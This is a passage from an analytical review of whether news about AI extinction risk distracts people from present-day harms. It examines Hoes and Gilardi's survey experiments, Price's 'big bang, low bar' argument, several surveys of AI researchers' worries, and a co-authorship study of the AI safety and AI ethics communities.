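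These links are weak, since a correlation of -0.22 accounts for only 5 percent of the variation. The link with bias is also uncertain, because twelve personal traits and sixteen concerns make 192 possible correlations, and with that many, a p-value of 0.002 can easily turn up by chance. The link with inequality is much more certain. Travis M. also treated correlations weaker than 0.15 as negligible, so a correlation of -0.16 counts as a finding but one of -0.14 does not. The results therefore don't show that conservatism affects concern about bias more than concern about superintelligence.

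Conservatism did not predict overall concern either. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* found a similar result for party affiliation in May 2024. Both results may be out of date, since Democrats were much more concerned than Republicans about both inequality and extinction in the ABC News poll of October 2026.

### What the longer descriptions changed

Participants who read the longer descriptions gave ratings 0.14 points higher on average, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Travis M. concludes that more detail does not meaningfully increase concern. But if people's average ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.9, a modest increase of 0.3 points would still be consistent with the data, given the size of the groups. The longer descriptions also covered all sixteen concerns, so the comparison does not test whether reading about superintelligence alone would make people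 worry less about bias.

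## Three experiments on whether existential risk news distracts from present harms

Correlations like those in the survey of sixteen AI concerns cannot test the distraction hypothesis. For individuals, the hypothesis is that reading about AI ending humanity makes people pay less attention to biased decisions, misinformation and job loss. Critics also say that talk of extinction distracts governments and funders, but that claim needs different evidence.

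In June 2023, the editors of *Nature* presented the hypothesis to a large scientific audience in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), they compared warnings about extinction to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the real issues. They also argued that fear of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

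Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list wrongful arrests, surveillance, wage theft by management software and deepfake pornography as the real threats from AI, and call extinction an imagined one. They argue that AI companies use warnings about extinction to misdirect regulators, and that the public should not be misled either. Bender repeated the argument in May 2026, telling the BBC that the companies want people to look away from environmental destruction and exploited labour (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, some academic ethicists also accuse technology leaders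 of monopolising the discussion with talk of distant disasters.

Warnings about extinction could make readers care less about present harms in at least three ways. Attention is limited, so thinking about extinction could leave less time to think about harms such as unfair rejections by hiring software. Those rejections could also look minor compared with extinction. Finally, the emphasis on extinction could suggest that other harms are not happening or don't matter, an implication the computer scientist Mark Riedl objected to. These effects are plausible, but Hanna and Bender, who describe present harms at length, offer no evidence that warnings about extinction make anyone care less about them.

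### Price's reply to the *Nature* editorial

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, answered the editorial within a month with *Nature and the Machines*, whose first version he wrote with Connelly (Price and Connelly, 2023). His slogan, "big bang, low bar", summarizes a rule of risk management: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Wrongly dismissing an extinction risk is a much worse mistake than wrongly taking it seriously, so Price thinks that anyone who dismisses the risk needs very strong grounds.

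Price uses aviation to suggest a crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from a technology that threatens the whole species. There are roughly 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, so about one flight in ten million ends in a serious accident. One objection is that such a limit would forbid almost anything, since somebody can always describe a big enough catastrophe. Price accepts the general point but thinks it is irrelevant here, because the probabilities AI researchers have given are far from tiny.

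On distraction, he asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk. He argues that regulation has to deal with both, and that decisions about today's systems limit later choices. He grants that time and money are finite, but thinks this favours a joint approach over two separate ones.

Price's argument is about what people ought to worry about. Even if he is right that existential risk deserves attention, people who attend to it might still think less about bias, and only an experiment can settle whether they do.

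### How the experiments worked

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three such experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in all, and described them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited participants through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part twice.

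Each study had four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about harms that AI causes today, which Hoes and Gilardi call immediate risks, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would read about different subjects but not differ in how well written or sensational their headlines were.

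Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated capability, meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause a given problem or be able to cause it. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this wording mixed up how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. In Study 3 they used all three questions, partly to check whether the earlier results held up. Participants in the first two studies rated one randomly chosen statement for each kind of outcome, while those in Study 3 rated all the statements.

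Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting the data: 18 for Study 1, 27 for Study 2 and 24 for Study 3. Registration stops researchers from choosing their hypotheses after seeing the results, but at the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four of the 69 would still appear to be confirmed by luck even if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi therefore give an adjusted p-value next to each ordinary one, to correct for the number of tests.

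### What the existential headlines changed

The table shows the effects of reading the existential headlines, in points on the rating scale. A p-value of 0.00 has been rounded to zero.

| Participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | p | Adjusted p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
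| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

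The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. This matters for interpreting the other results in the table, because headlines that didn't change people's views of existential risk would probably not have distracted them from bias.

In Study 1, the same headlines also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. Perhaps people who have just read that AI may escape human control see it as more powerful in general, and so more able to spread misinformation or take jobs. The increase was smaller in Study 3 and could easily be due to chance after accounting for the number of tests.

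Study 2 produced the one result that favours the critics. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value is 0.051, which is too close to the conventional threshold of 0.05 to treat the result as no effect. The fall is also larger than any other effect in the table, though the five-point scales leave less room for movement. We would expect a fall on this question if people had started judging immediate harms against extinction. If anything, participants in the same study rated immediate harms as somewhat more likely. The two results are compatible, since someone can think that AI will probably produce biased decisions and also that such decisions matter less than they used to think.

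If this fall was real and general, Study 3 should have shown it again, but its estimate was slightly positive, at 0.11. The p-value of 0.45 puts that estimate about 0.755 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is 0.11 / 0.755, or about 0.146. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about −0.18 to 0.40. Study 3 is therefore hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42 among Americans like its participants, but not with a fall of 0.1 or 0.15.

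By the same method, the standard error in Study 2 was at most 0.15. The two estimates differ by 0.53 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in a hundred pairs of studies. That figure slightly exaggerates how unusual the gap is, because this is the most discordant pair in the table, but differences in design may also explain part of it. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, and everyone in it rated a single immediate harm, while participants in Study 3 rated several. Both results could be right if British readers reacted differently, or if one of the statements was especially easy to dismiss next to extinction. The simple average of the two is a fall of about 0.16 points, with an interval from about −0.36 to just above zero.

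Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence that existential risk narratives distract people from immediate harms. That is a fair summary of the table and more cautious than their title. Hoes was also careful in University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. The evidence against distraction is strongest for capability. On the five-point scale in Study 3, the interval for immediate harms runs from about 0.02 to 0.22, which excludes a decrease. For impact, a small distraction effect remains possible.

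### How worried participants were to begin with

The other main result is that participants in every group in Study 3 thought AI was less capable of causing existential risks than immediate ones, and thought existential outcomes were less likely. This matches most of the opinion polls. Gilardi goes further in the university's press release, saying that respondents are "much more worried" about present risks, but that depends on which question is used to measure worry, since participants rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally.

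That equality is odd because, taken literally, it means people consider biased decisions or lost jobs about as significant as the end of humanity. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked American voters about similar risks, the voters judged existential ones much more damaging. The difference may arise because the scale stops at 10, so someone who has rated an immediate harm 8 or 9 can rate extinction only slightly higher. People may also have answered with their own lives in mind, where losing a job is easy to picture. Either way, the impact question may be a poor way to detect a change in how people weigh the two kinds of risk, and it is the only question on which the results leaned towards distraction.

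### The effect in the other direction

News about present-day harms could also distract people from existential risk, or make them more worried about it. The experiments could test this, because one of the four groups read headlines about immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi plot how this group rated existential risks in Study 3, but the article gives no coefficient or p-value for the difference from the control group. Their conclusion therefore covers only the effect of existential risk news on concern about present harms, and there is no good reason to assume that it holds in reverse. Warnings about extinction might make AI seem more powerful and so more dangerous in every way, whereas stories about biased, error-prone algorithms might make it seem too incompetent to take over the world.

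The same group would also allow a better test of the original hypothesis. Comparing readers of existential headlines with people who read nothing measures the effect of adding extinction stories to the news. Critics often have a different concern, that a story about extinction takes the space a story about discrimination would have filled. Testing this requires comparing readers of the existential headlines with readers of the immediate-harm headlines. If the immediate-harm headlines raise concern about bias and the existential ones leave it unchanged, replacing one with the other leaves the public less concerned about bias than it could have been, even though nobody's concern has fallen. Hoes and Gilardi have deposited their data and code in a public archive, so other researchers could run both comparisons.

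### Two factors and one general level of worry

Hoes and Gilardi first report a factor analysis in which existential and immediate risks loaded on different factors, which they interpret as a sign that the two are distinct constructs. This is compatible with the survey of sixteen AI concerns, where one factor accounted for about half of the variance in the answers, because distinct factors can still be strongly correlated.

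Take six questions, three about immediate harms and three about existential risks. Suppose that each has a loading of 0.8 on its own factor, and that the two factors correlate at 0.7. Two questions of the same kind then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and two questions of different kinds at 0.64 × 0.7 ≈ 0.45. The first component, which here is simply the sum of all six answers, accounts for this share of the variance:

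(1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.448) / 6 = 3.62 / 6 ≈ 0.60

The second component is the difference between the two sets of answers. It accounts for (1 + 2 × 0.64 − 3 × 0.448) / 6, or about 16 percent, and each of the remaining four accounts for 6 percent. Because the first component is so dominant, a researcher could reasonably speak of a general level of concern. But a single factor couldn't reproduce all the correlations in the same answers, because questions of the same kind correlate more strongly than questions of different kinds.

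The two researchers might not notice that they agreed. A common rule of thumb keeps only components that account for more variance than a single question does. In this example, the second component accounts for slightly less (0.94 of a question's variance), so a researcher who followed the rule would report one factor even though two had produced the answers.

We can also put a general concern factor above the two specific ones. If each of those loaded 0.84 on it, they would correlate at 0.84 × 0.84, or about 0.7. People would then differ mainly in how much they worry about AI overall, and less in whether extinction or present-day harm worries them more.

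The choice of questions explains the rest of the difference, since only one of the sixteen concerns clearly mentioned the end of humanity, whereas Hoes and Gilardi wrote their statements to represent two categories. But they do not report how strongly their two factors correlate, and a correlation near zero would also produce two factors. In the example, lowering the correlation from 0.7 to 0.2 reduces the first component's share to 44 percent and raises the second's to 32 percent, so it would no longer make much sense to speak of a general level of concern.

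The effects of the headlines give a rough hint that the two concerns partly overlap. In Study 1, the existential headlines raised ratings of existential capability by 0.28 and of immediate capability by 0.18, nearly two thirds as much. In Study 3, the rise for immediate harms was about half the rise for existential risks on both scales. We would expect equal rises if the two concerns were a single quantity that all the questions measured equally well, and no rise for immediate harms if they were unrelated. The results fall between these two cases, although the Study 3 rises for immediate harms are too uncertain to be strong evidence by themselves.

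### Belief, attention and money

People can be distracted from a problem without changing their beliefs about it. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants directly about immediate harms, which reminded everyone of those harms, including people who had just read about extinction. If the headlines had distracted participants from bias, the question would have undone that effect. Researchers could avoid this by first asking participants to write down whatever worries them about AI, then counting how many mention bias or jobs unprompted.

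The rating scales also don't make participants choose between risks. A participant can give both kinds a 9, whereas a donor with $100, or a voter writing one letter to Congress, has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did include some questions that required more of a trade-off. In the first two studies they asked participants to rank risks, to say how important other social problems were, and to support or sign a petition for responsible AI development. They dropped these questions in Study 3, and the article concentrates on capability, likelihood and impact. A stricter test would show some participants the existential headlines, then give all participants real money to divide between a charity that fights algorithmic discrimination and one that works on extinction risk. This would be a harder test of Price's view that caring about one risk need not come at the other's expense, because money given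 to one charity couldn't go to the other.

Reading five headlines is also a weak intervention. It raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, so any distraction would probably be smaller still and hard to detect even with thousands of participants. People who follow the subject for months may react differently from people who read five headlines in a paid survey, and those who join one camp sometimes become openly dismissive of the other. An average effect near zero could also hide a distracted minority if other participants became more worried about everything.

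Heavier exposure to warnings about existential risk does seem to change people's views more, at least when they are new to the subject. In March 2026, Greg Kestin and Nate Soares surveyed the audience before and after an hour-long event at Harvard where Soares spoke about the danger of superhuman AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the 89 people who answered both times raised their average estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The audience had chosen to attend and there was no control group, so part of the rise may reflect a wish to agree with the speaker. Kestin and Soares also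 did not ask about bias, jobs or any other present-day harm. A question about such harms before and after the event would have let them look for distraction under much heavier exposure than Hoes and Gilardi's.

Another limitation is that all three experiments took place in the first half of 2024, well before the wave of news about AI and extinction in September 2026. Polls from that autumn are somewhat reassuring, because 65 percent of American adults still saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs after weeks of such news. That result is hard to reconcile with a large distraction effect, but it doesn't rule out a small one, since nobody knows what the figure would have been without the news.

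### Responses since publication

No independent team appears to have published a replication, so Study 3 is still the best check on the first two studies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as if it were human, counts the results as evidence against a simple distraction hypothesis for individuals, but treats the effects on institutional agendas and funding as an open question.

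A test of campaign messages used a different method and points to a similar conclusion. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared how well various themes mobilised 1,063 respondents. Existential risk performed worst, and jobs and children performed best. They suggest that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot relate stories about extinction to their own lives. If they are right, warnings about extinction would do little to distract most people from job loss. However, the test did not measure whether hearing one message made people care less about the subject of another.

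The best-known response came from Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI. When the article appeared, he called it a nice paper and acknowledged that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He added that the paper had not changed his mind, because he had given up the argument more than a year earlier and had since said so in talks and on podcasts. He also said he no longer believed the version about advocacy coalitions and policy. His retraction shows that a well-informed critic of extinction warnings could abandon the argument on other grounds, but it is not evidence of how persuasive the experiments are.

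Narayanan withdrew the distraction argument, but he can still deny that extinction from AI is urgent. In May 2023 he had written *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) with Seth Lazar and Jeremy Howard, in response to the Center for AI Safety's statement. They argued that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and that extinction from AI was not obviously as pressing as a continuing pandemic or the threat of nuclear war over Ukraine. They added that if the signatories really believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. None of this depends on whether reading about extinction makes people care less about bias.

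## Surveys of AI researchers that asked about both concerns

In May and June 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, surveyed their own field. In the NLP Community Metasurvey, they asked colleagues whether they agreed with 32 contested statements, including some about catastrophic risk and some about ethics. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the answers of 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5 percent of those who qualified.

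The statement closest to existential risk, number 3-4, was that "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems" could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36 percent agreed at least weakly. Some respondents commented that nuclear war was too strong a comparison and that they would have agreed with something milder. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36 percent understates how many researchers were seriously concerned about AI's negative impacts. That is probably right, but the figure may well overstate how many feared extinction, because humanity could survive a nuclear war and people can consider an outcome plausible without worrying about it much.

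### Who thought a catastrophe was plausible

In the Metasurvey, 46 percent of women agreed with statement 3-4, as did 53 percent of people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority in the field. Each group made up about a quarter of the sample, so agreement must have been about 33 percent among everyone except women, and about 30 percent among everyone outside the minority groups. This pattern doesn't fit the common stereotype that only privileged people worry about catastrophic risk from AI, because the present harms mostly fall on others.

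Michael and colleagues suggest that these researchers doubt society's ability to manage dangerous technology because AI has already harmed groups like theirs. If so, awareness of present-day harms is one reason some people fear a catastrophe. But this is a guess, since the survey had no question about reasons.

The breakdown is good evidence against the word "only" in the stereotype, but shows little more. The minority group had about 85 members, so its 53 percent has a margin of error of roughly 11 points, and the correlation between belonging to the group and agreeing with the statement was just 0.19. All the respondents were published researchers, so the results are weak evidence about people who are disadvantaged in other ways. The stereotype may also be about who leads the organisations that campaign on extinction, which is a separate question.

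Women showed a different pattern in a later survey, run in 2023 by AI Impacts, a research group that focuses on existential risk and has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, writes in the group's *FAQ* that women generally expected less extreme outcomes from AI, whether good or bad. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia gave higher estimates of the risk of extinction or disempowerment than others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this is a worry of Western elites.

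### Links between catastrophe and ethics in the Metasurvey

Women in the Metasurvey were also more likely than men to say that releasing an easily misused system is unethical (74 percent versus 53 percent) and that the carbon footprint of large models should be a major concern (78 percent versus 51 percent). These group figures do not establish that the same women held both kinds of concern, for the same reason that party patterns were weak evidence in the American polls.

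Michael and colleagues did compare answers person by person. They list the 20 strongest correlations between statements from different sections of the survey, the weakest of which is 0.28. None of the 20 is between statement 3-4 and a statement about ethics, so any such correlation must lie between about -0.28 and 0.28, well below the average of 0.48 in the survey of sixteen AI concerns. However, most of the ethics statements were about principles, such as whether governments should regulate NLP or whether ethics can conflict with scientific progress. None measured how much respondents worried about bias or job loss, so it isn't surprising that they correlate only weakly with a statement about a fear.

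The paper gives figures for only one such link, which concerns NLP's overall effect on the world. Among researchers who expected NLP to have a positive impact in future, 32 percent thought a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was plausible, compared with 60 percent of those who did not. That amounts to a correlation of about -0.2, but part of it is circular, because anyone who expects such a catastrophe has good reason to doubt that the field will do more good than harm.

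A principal component analysis of all the answers suggests a small tendency for worry about advanced AI to accompany worry about present-day harms. One component, which explained 5.5 percent of the variance, combined the views that artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely a system with human-level ability across most tasks) should be a priority for NLP researchers, that releasing easily misused systems is unethical, and that carbon footprints are a major concern. Statement 3-4 featured more prominently in a different component, alongside pessimism about whole lines of current research.

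The largest component, which explained 11.7 percent of the variance, was about faith in ever larger models. Michael and colleagues doubt that one could describe the field as a few opposing camps. These percentages aren't comparable to the 50 percent for the sixteen concerns, because the Metasurvey analysis covered 101 variables, including respondents' demographic details and their opinions on linguistics, and most had nothing to do with worry.

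### Ratings in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts asks more directly about worries. It invites every researcher it can reach who has published at certain leading conferences or in a leading journal. The 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 2,052 people replied to 19,874 invitations, and that the analysis used 1,580 of the replies after AI Impacts removed those from people it had invited by mistake.

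Respondents rated how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Eighty-three percent said that AI making it easier to spread false information, for example through deepfakes, deserves substantial or extreme concern, and 77 percent said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69 and 72 percent said so of authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, growing inequality, and dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Fewer said so of loss of control, with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals and 43 percent for AI that causes a catastrophe.

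The published accounts of these ratings give a share for each scenario but no correlations between them. If the same people rated both misinformation and AI with badly set goals, the shares of 83 and 46 percent add up to 129 percent, so at least 29 percent of respondents were highly concerned about both. That is nearly two thirds of those who were highly concerned about badly set goals, but the correlation could still be anywhere from about -0.49 to 0.42. Nearly everyone in AI Impacts' surveys also estimates the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, so AI Impacts could use its own data to check whether people who give high estimates are also more concerned about inequality and misinformation.

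These estimates have risen. The median was 10 percent in the latest survey, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean was 18 percent. With three versions of the question combined, 51 percent of researchers put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more. The median exaggerates the change somewhat, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a modest shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5 to 10.

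Meanwhile, concern about present-day harms hardly changed. *Researchers Weigh in on AI Concerns*, from America's New Majority Project, gives the 2023 shares as 86 percent for false information and 79 percent for manipulation, three and two points above the latest figures. If attention to extinction were crowding out these concerns among researchers, we might expect a larger fall. But the respondents were not the same people in both years, and other events could have kept concern about misinformation high.

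In the latest survey, 72 percent of respondents wanted more safety research. This is weaker evidence of either concern, because AI Impacts defines safety research as any research aimed mainly at minimising AI's risks, and its examples include both policy research and work on existential risk.

### The University College London survey

Some critics question these figures. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey might have been biased towards alarm. Researchers at University College London (UCL) objected more fundamentally to asking for probabilities, which they said treats AI researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

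AI Impacts replies that its invitations do not mention risk, and that in 2023 respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5 percent. This is good evidence that the result did not come from a worried minority volunteering in large numbers. It also makes the estimate a poorer measure of worry, because people who have hardly thought about a subject are presumably not very worried about it.

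*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by a UCL team, which invited 99,516 researchers with recent AI preprints in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. One question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", let researchers answer in their own words, and 3,718 did. The team sorted these answers by hand into about fifty categories. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the impact on jobs. Existential risk had 3.4 percent, and a separate category for alignment and control had 4.0 percent.

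The results therefore depend partly on how finely the team divided the categories. Disempowerment (1.0 percent) and advanced AI (2.0 percent) were also separate categories. Adding these and alignment raises the share from 3.4 percent to as much as 10.4 percent, though some of those answers weren't about catastrophe. Merging the most common worries would also raise their share, and nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious, mistaken, excessive or uncritical use.

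Karanam, who did most of the sorting, answers the question in the title of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*, but adds in the text that the 3 percent figure doesn't tell the full story, because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* is less careful, presenting a finding about researchers' greatest worry as one about whether they worry at all.

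The same inference would lead us to conclude that AI researchers don't worry about discrimination either, since only 4.5 percent of the answers mentioned bias and 3.8 percent mentioned inequality. A comparison with the AI Impacts ratings shows how much every share depends on the type of question.

| Concern | Substantial or extreme concern (AI Impacts, December 2024) | Named as greatest worry (UCL, mid-2024) |
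| --- | --- | --- |
| Misinformation | 83% | 8.8% |
| Manipulation of opinion | 77% | 1.9% |
| Inequality | 69–72% | 3.8% |
| Authoritarian control | 69–72% | No separate category |
| Loss of control (badly set goals; alignment and control) | 46% | 4.0% |
| Catastrophe (AI causing one; existential risk) | 43% | 3.4% |

The surveys used different samples and wording, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The share in the UCL survey is 9 times smaller for misinformation, about 13 times smaller for catastrophe and about 18 times smaller for inequality, so the difference for catastrophe is not unusual.

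AI Impacts has criticised how the UCL team recruited its respondents. It puts the UCL response rate at 4 percent, compared with 15 percent for its own 2023 survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent, which is the share of invited people who started the UCL questionnaire. About 4.3 percent of those invited ended up in the analysis. Response rates this low would skew the results if worried people were especially likely or unlikely to reply, which could have happened in either survey. The latest AI Impacts survey had a response rate of about 10 percent.

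### Why a single answer makes concerns compete

Suppose a researcher's worry about a topic is the sum of their general level of worry about AI, g, and the amount by which that topic stands out for them, s. A rating scale records g + s. Researchers with a high g rate every topic higher, which makes ratings of different topics correlate across people. But a researcher's greatest worry is the topic with the largest s, because adding the same g to every topic doesn't change their order. A very anxious researcher and a very calm one can therefore give the same answer, so asking about the greatest worry cannot reveal even a strong general concern factor.

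Such a question also forces the correlation between topics to be negative, since nobody can name two. When a share p of people name one topic and a share q name another, the correlation is

r = −√(pq / ((1 − p)(1 − q)))

With only two topics, the correlation (r) between naming one and naming the other is -1. With the UCL shares for misinformation and existential risk, it would be about -0.06, because the answers are spread over fifty categories and most people name neither. Even if every respondent were deeply worried about both, r could not rise above zero.

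In practice the UCL question was slightly less strict than this, because the team could put an answer in up to three categories. The published percentages add up to about 137, so the average answer fell into about 1.4 categories. The team could count how often existential risk appeared together with bias or jobs, but a low count would mean little because respondents had been asked for only one thing.

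A rating question can overstate concern. It is easy to call something a substantial concern, so people may do so for every item on a list, including items they would never have thought of themselves. The open question shows what comes to mind first, which is useful to anyone deciding where to spend limited money or attention.

One comparison in the UCL survey bears on whether the two concerns go together. About half of the researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable, and about a quarter disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment (5 percent against 1 percent), but also more likely to name privacy (5 percent against 2 percent). They were much less likely to name hype (2 percent against 10 percent). So they did not name existential risk at the expense of privacy. The sharper contrast is between people worried about where AI is heading and those worried that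 others exaggerate what it can do. However, privacy is only one present-day harm, and these are again group averages.

### The same researchers asked in both ways

When two surveys get different results, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from their samples. Saeri and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the same 272 experts to rate all 24 risks and name their top three concerns. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that dangerous AI capabilities had the joint highest severity rating but tied for fourth among the top concerns. They were named by 21.6 percent of experts, behind weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent), centralisation of power and disinformation. The experts as a group judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, but an expert who was seriously worried about all 18 could name only three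 as top concerns.

The most recent survey, by the online publication Cybernews, also asked both kinds of question. It polled 103 authors of AI papers from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3 percent found it somewhat plausible. But when asked for the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9 percent chose malicious use and 28.2 percent chose structural effects such as economic upheaval and the concentration of power, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Fewer respondents chose AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human intentions than chose either of these.

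Of these researchers, 64 percent found a major risk from self-improving AI plausible and 66 percent chose malicious use or structural effects as the main danger, so at least 30 percent did both. The second question alone could therefore understate concern about AI itself becoming dangerous. The sample is small, though, and the overlap may include people who mainly fear that somebody will use a self-improving system to build a biological weapon, since malicious use included such weapons.

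## Who writes papers with whom in AI safety and AI ethics

Publication records show whom AI researchers work with, so they are evidence about claim (d), that the AI ethics and AI safety communities cooperate. In the largest study of such records, Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of the links between co-authors are within one field, and they call the divide a "schism". But they also classify 51 percent of the authors in the network as "mixed", meaning that their work touches on both fields.

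### How Roytburg and Miller sorted papers and authors

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general, and three specialise in ethics or in secure and trustworthy systems. The researchers left out preprints, partly because these have not passed peer review and partly to avoid counting papers twice.

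They drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "red teaming", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". They found 11,831 papers that matched at least one keyword. They then used a language model to screen each title and abstract and keep only papers mainly about AI safety or AI ethics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

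Each paper's score is its number of safety matches divided by all its matches. A paper with a score of 1 is pure safety, one with a score of 0 is pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. Authors get a score in the same way from all their papers. Roytburg and Miller then dropped the 78 percent of authors who had only one paper, because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse.

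| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers (6,442) | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| All authors (20,690) | 46.5% | 35.1% | 18.3% |
| Authors with at least two papers (4,564) | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

### Homophily in a network of six authors

Homophily is the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. Suppose authors A, B and C have written two safety papers together, and D, E and F have written two ethics papers together. C and D then write a paper that covers both subjects. If each pair of co-authors counts as one link, however many papers they have written together, each trio has three links, and C and D add a seventh. Six of the seven links are within a group, so homophily is 86 percent.

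Six people form 15 pairs, and only 6 of those pairs are within a trio, so if we assigned the labels at random, we would expect homophily of 40 percent, compared with the actual 86 percent. There are 20 ways to label three of the six as safety authors. Only two of them, the real labeling and the one that swaps the two groups, give 86 percent, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1.

Roytburg and Miller ran the same kind of test, shuffling the labels at random 1,000 times. They also ran a test that redrew the links at random while keeping each author's number of links the same. Homophily was far higher in the real network than in the shuffled or redrawn ones, with p-values well below 0.01.

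### How both figures can be true

In the example, C and D are both mixed authors, since their joint paper matches both lists of keywords. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot share a paper, because it would have to score both 1 and 0. Every link between the fields therefore involves at least one mixed author. Homophily among exclusive authors would be 100 percent by definition, so Roytburg and Miller cannot be right to describe the 83.1 percent as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

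They do not state how they counted mixed authors, but we can work it out from their other results. They report that 73.5 percent of safety authors' links go to other safety authors, and that 68.2 percent of ethics authors' links go to other ethics authors. For every link between the fields, there must then be 0.735 / 0.265 = 2.77 links within safety and 0.682 / 0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. With only two groups, overall homophily would be:

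(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 0.831

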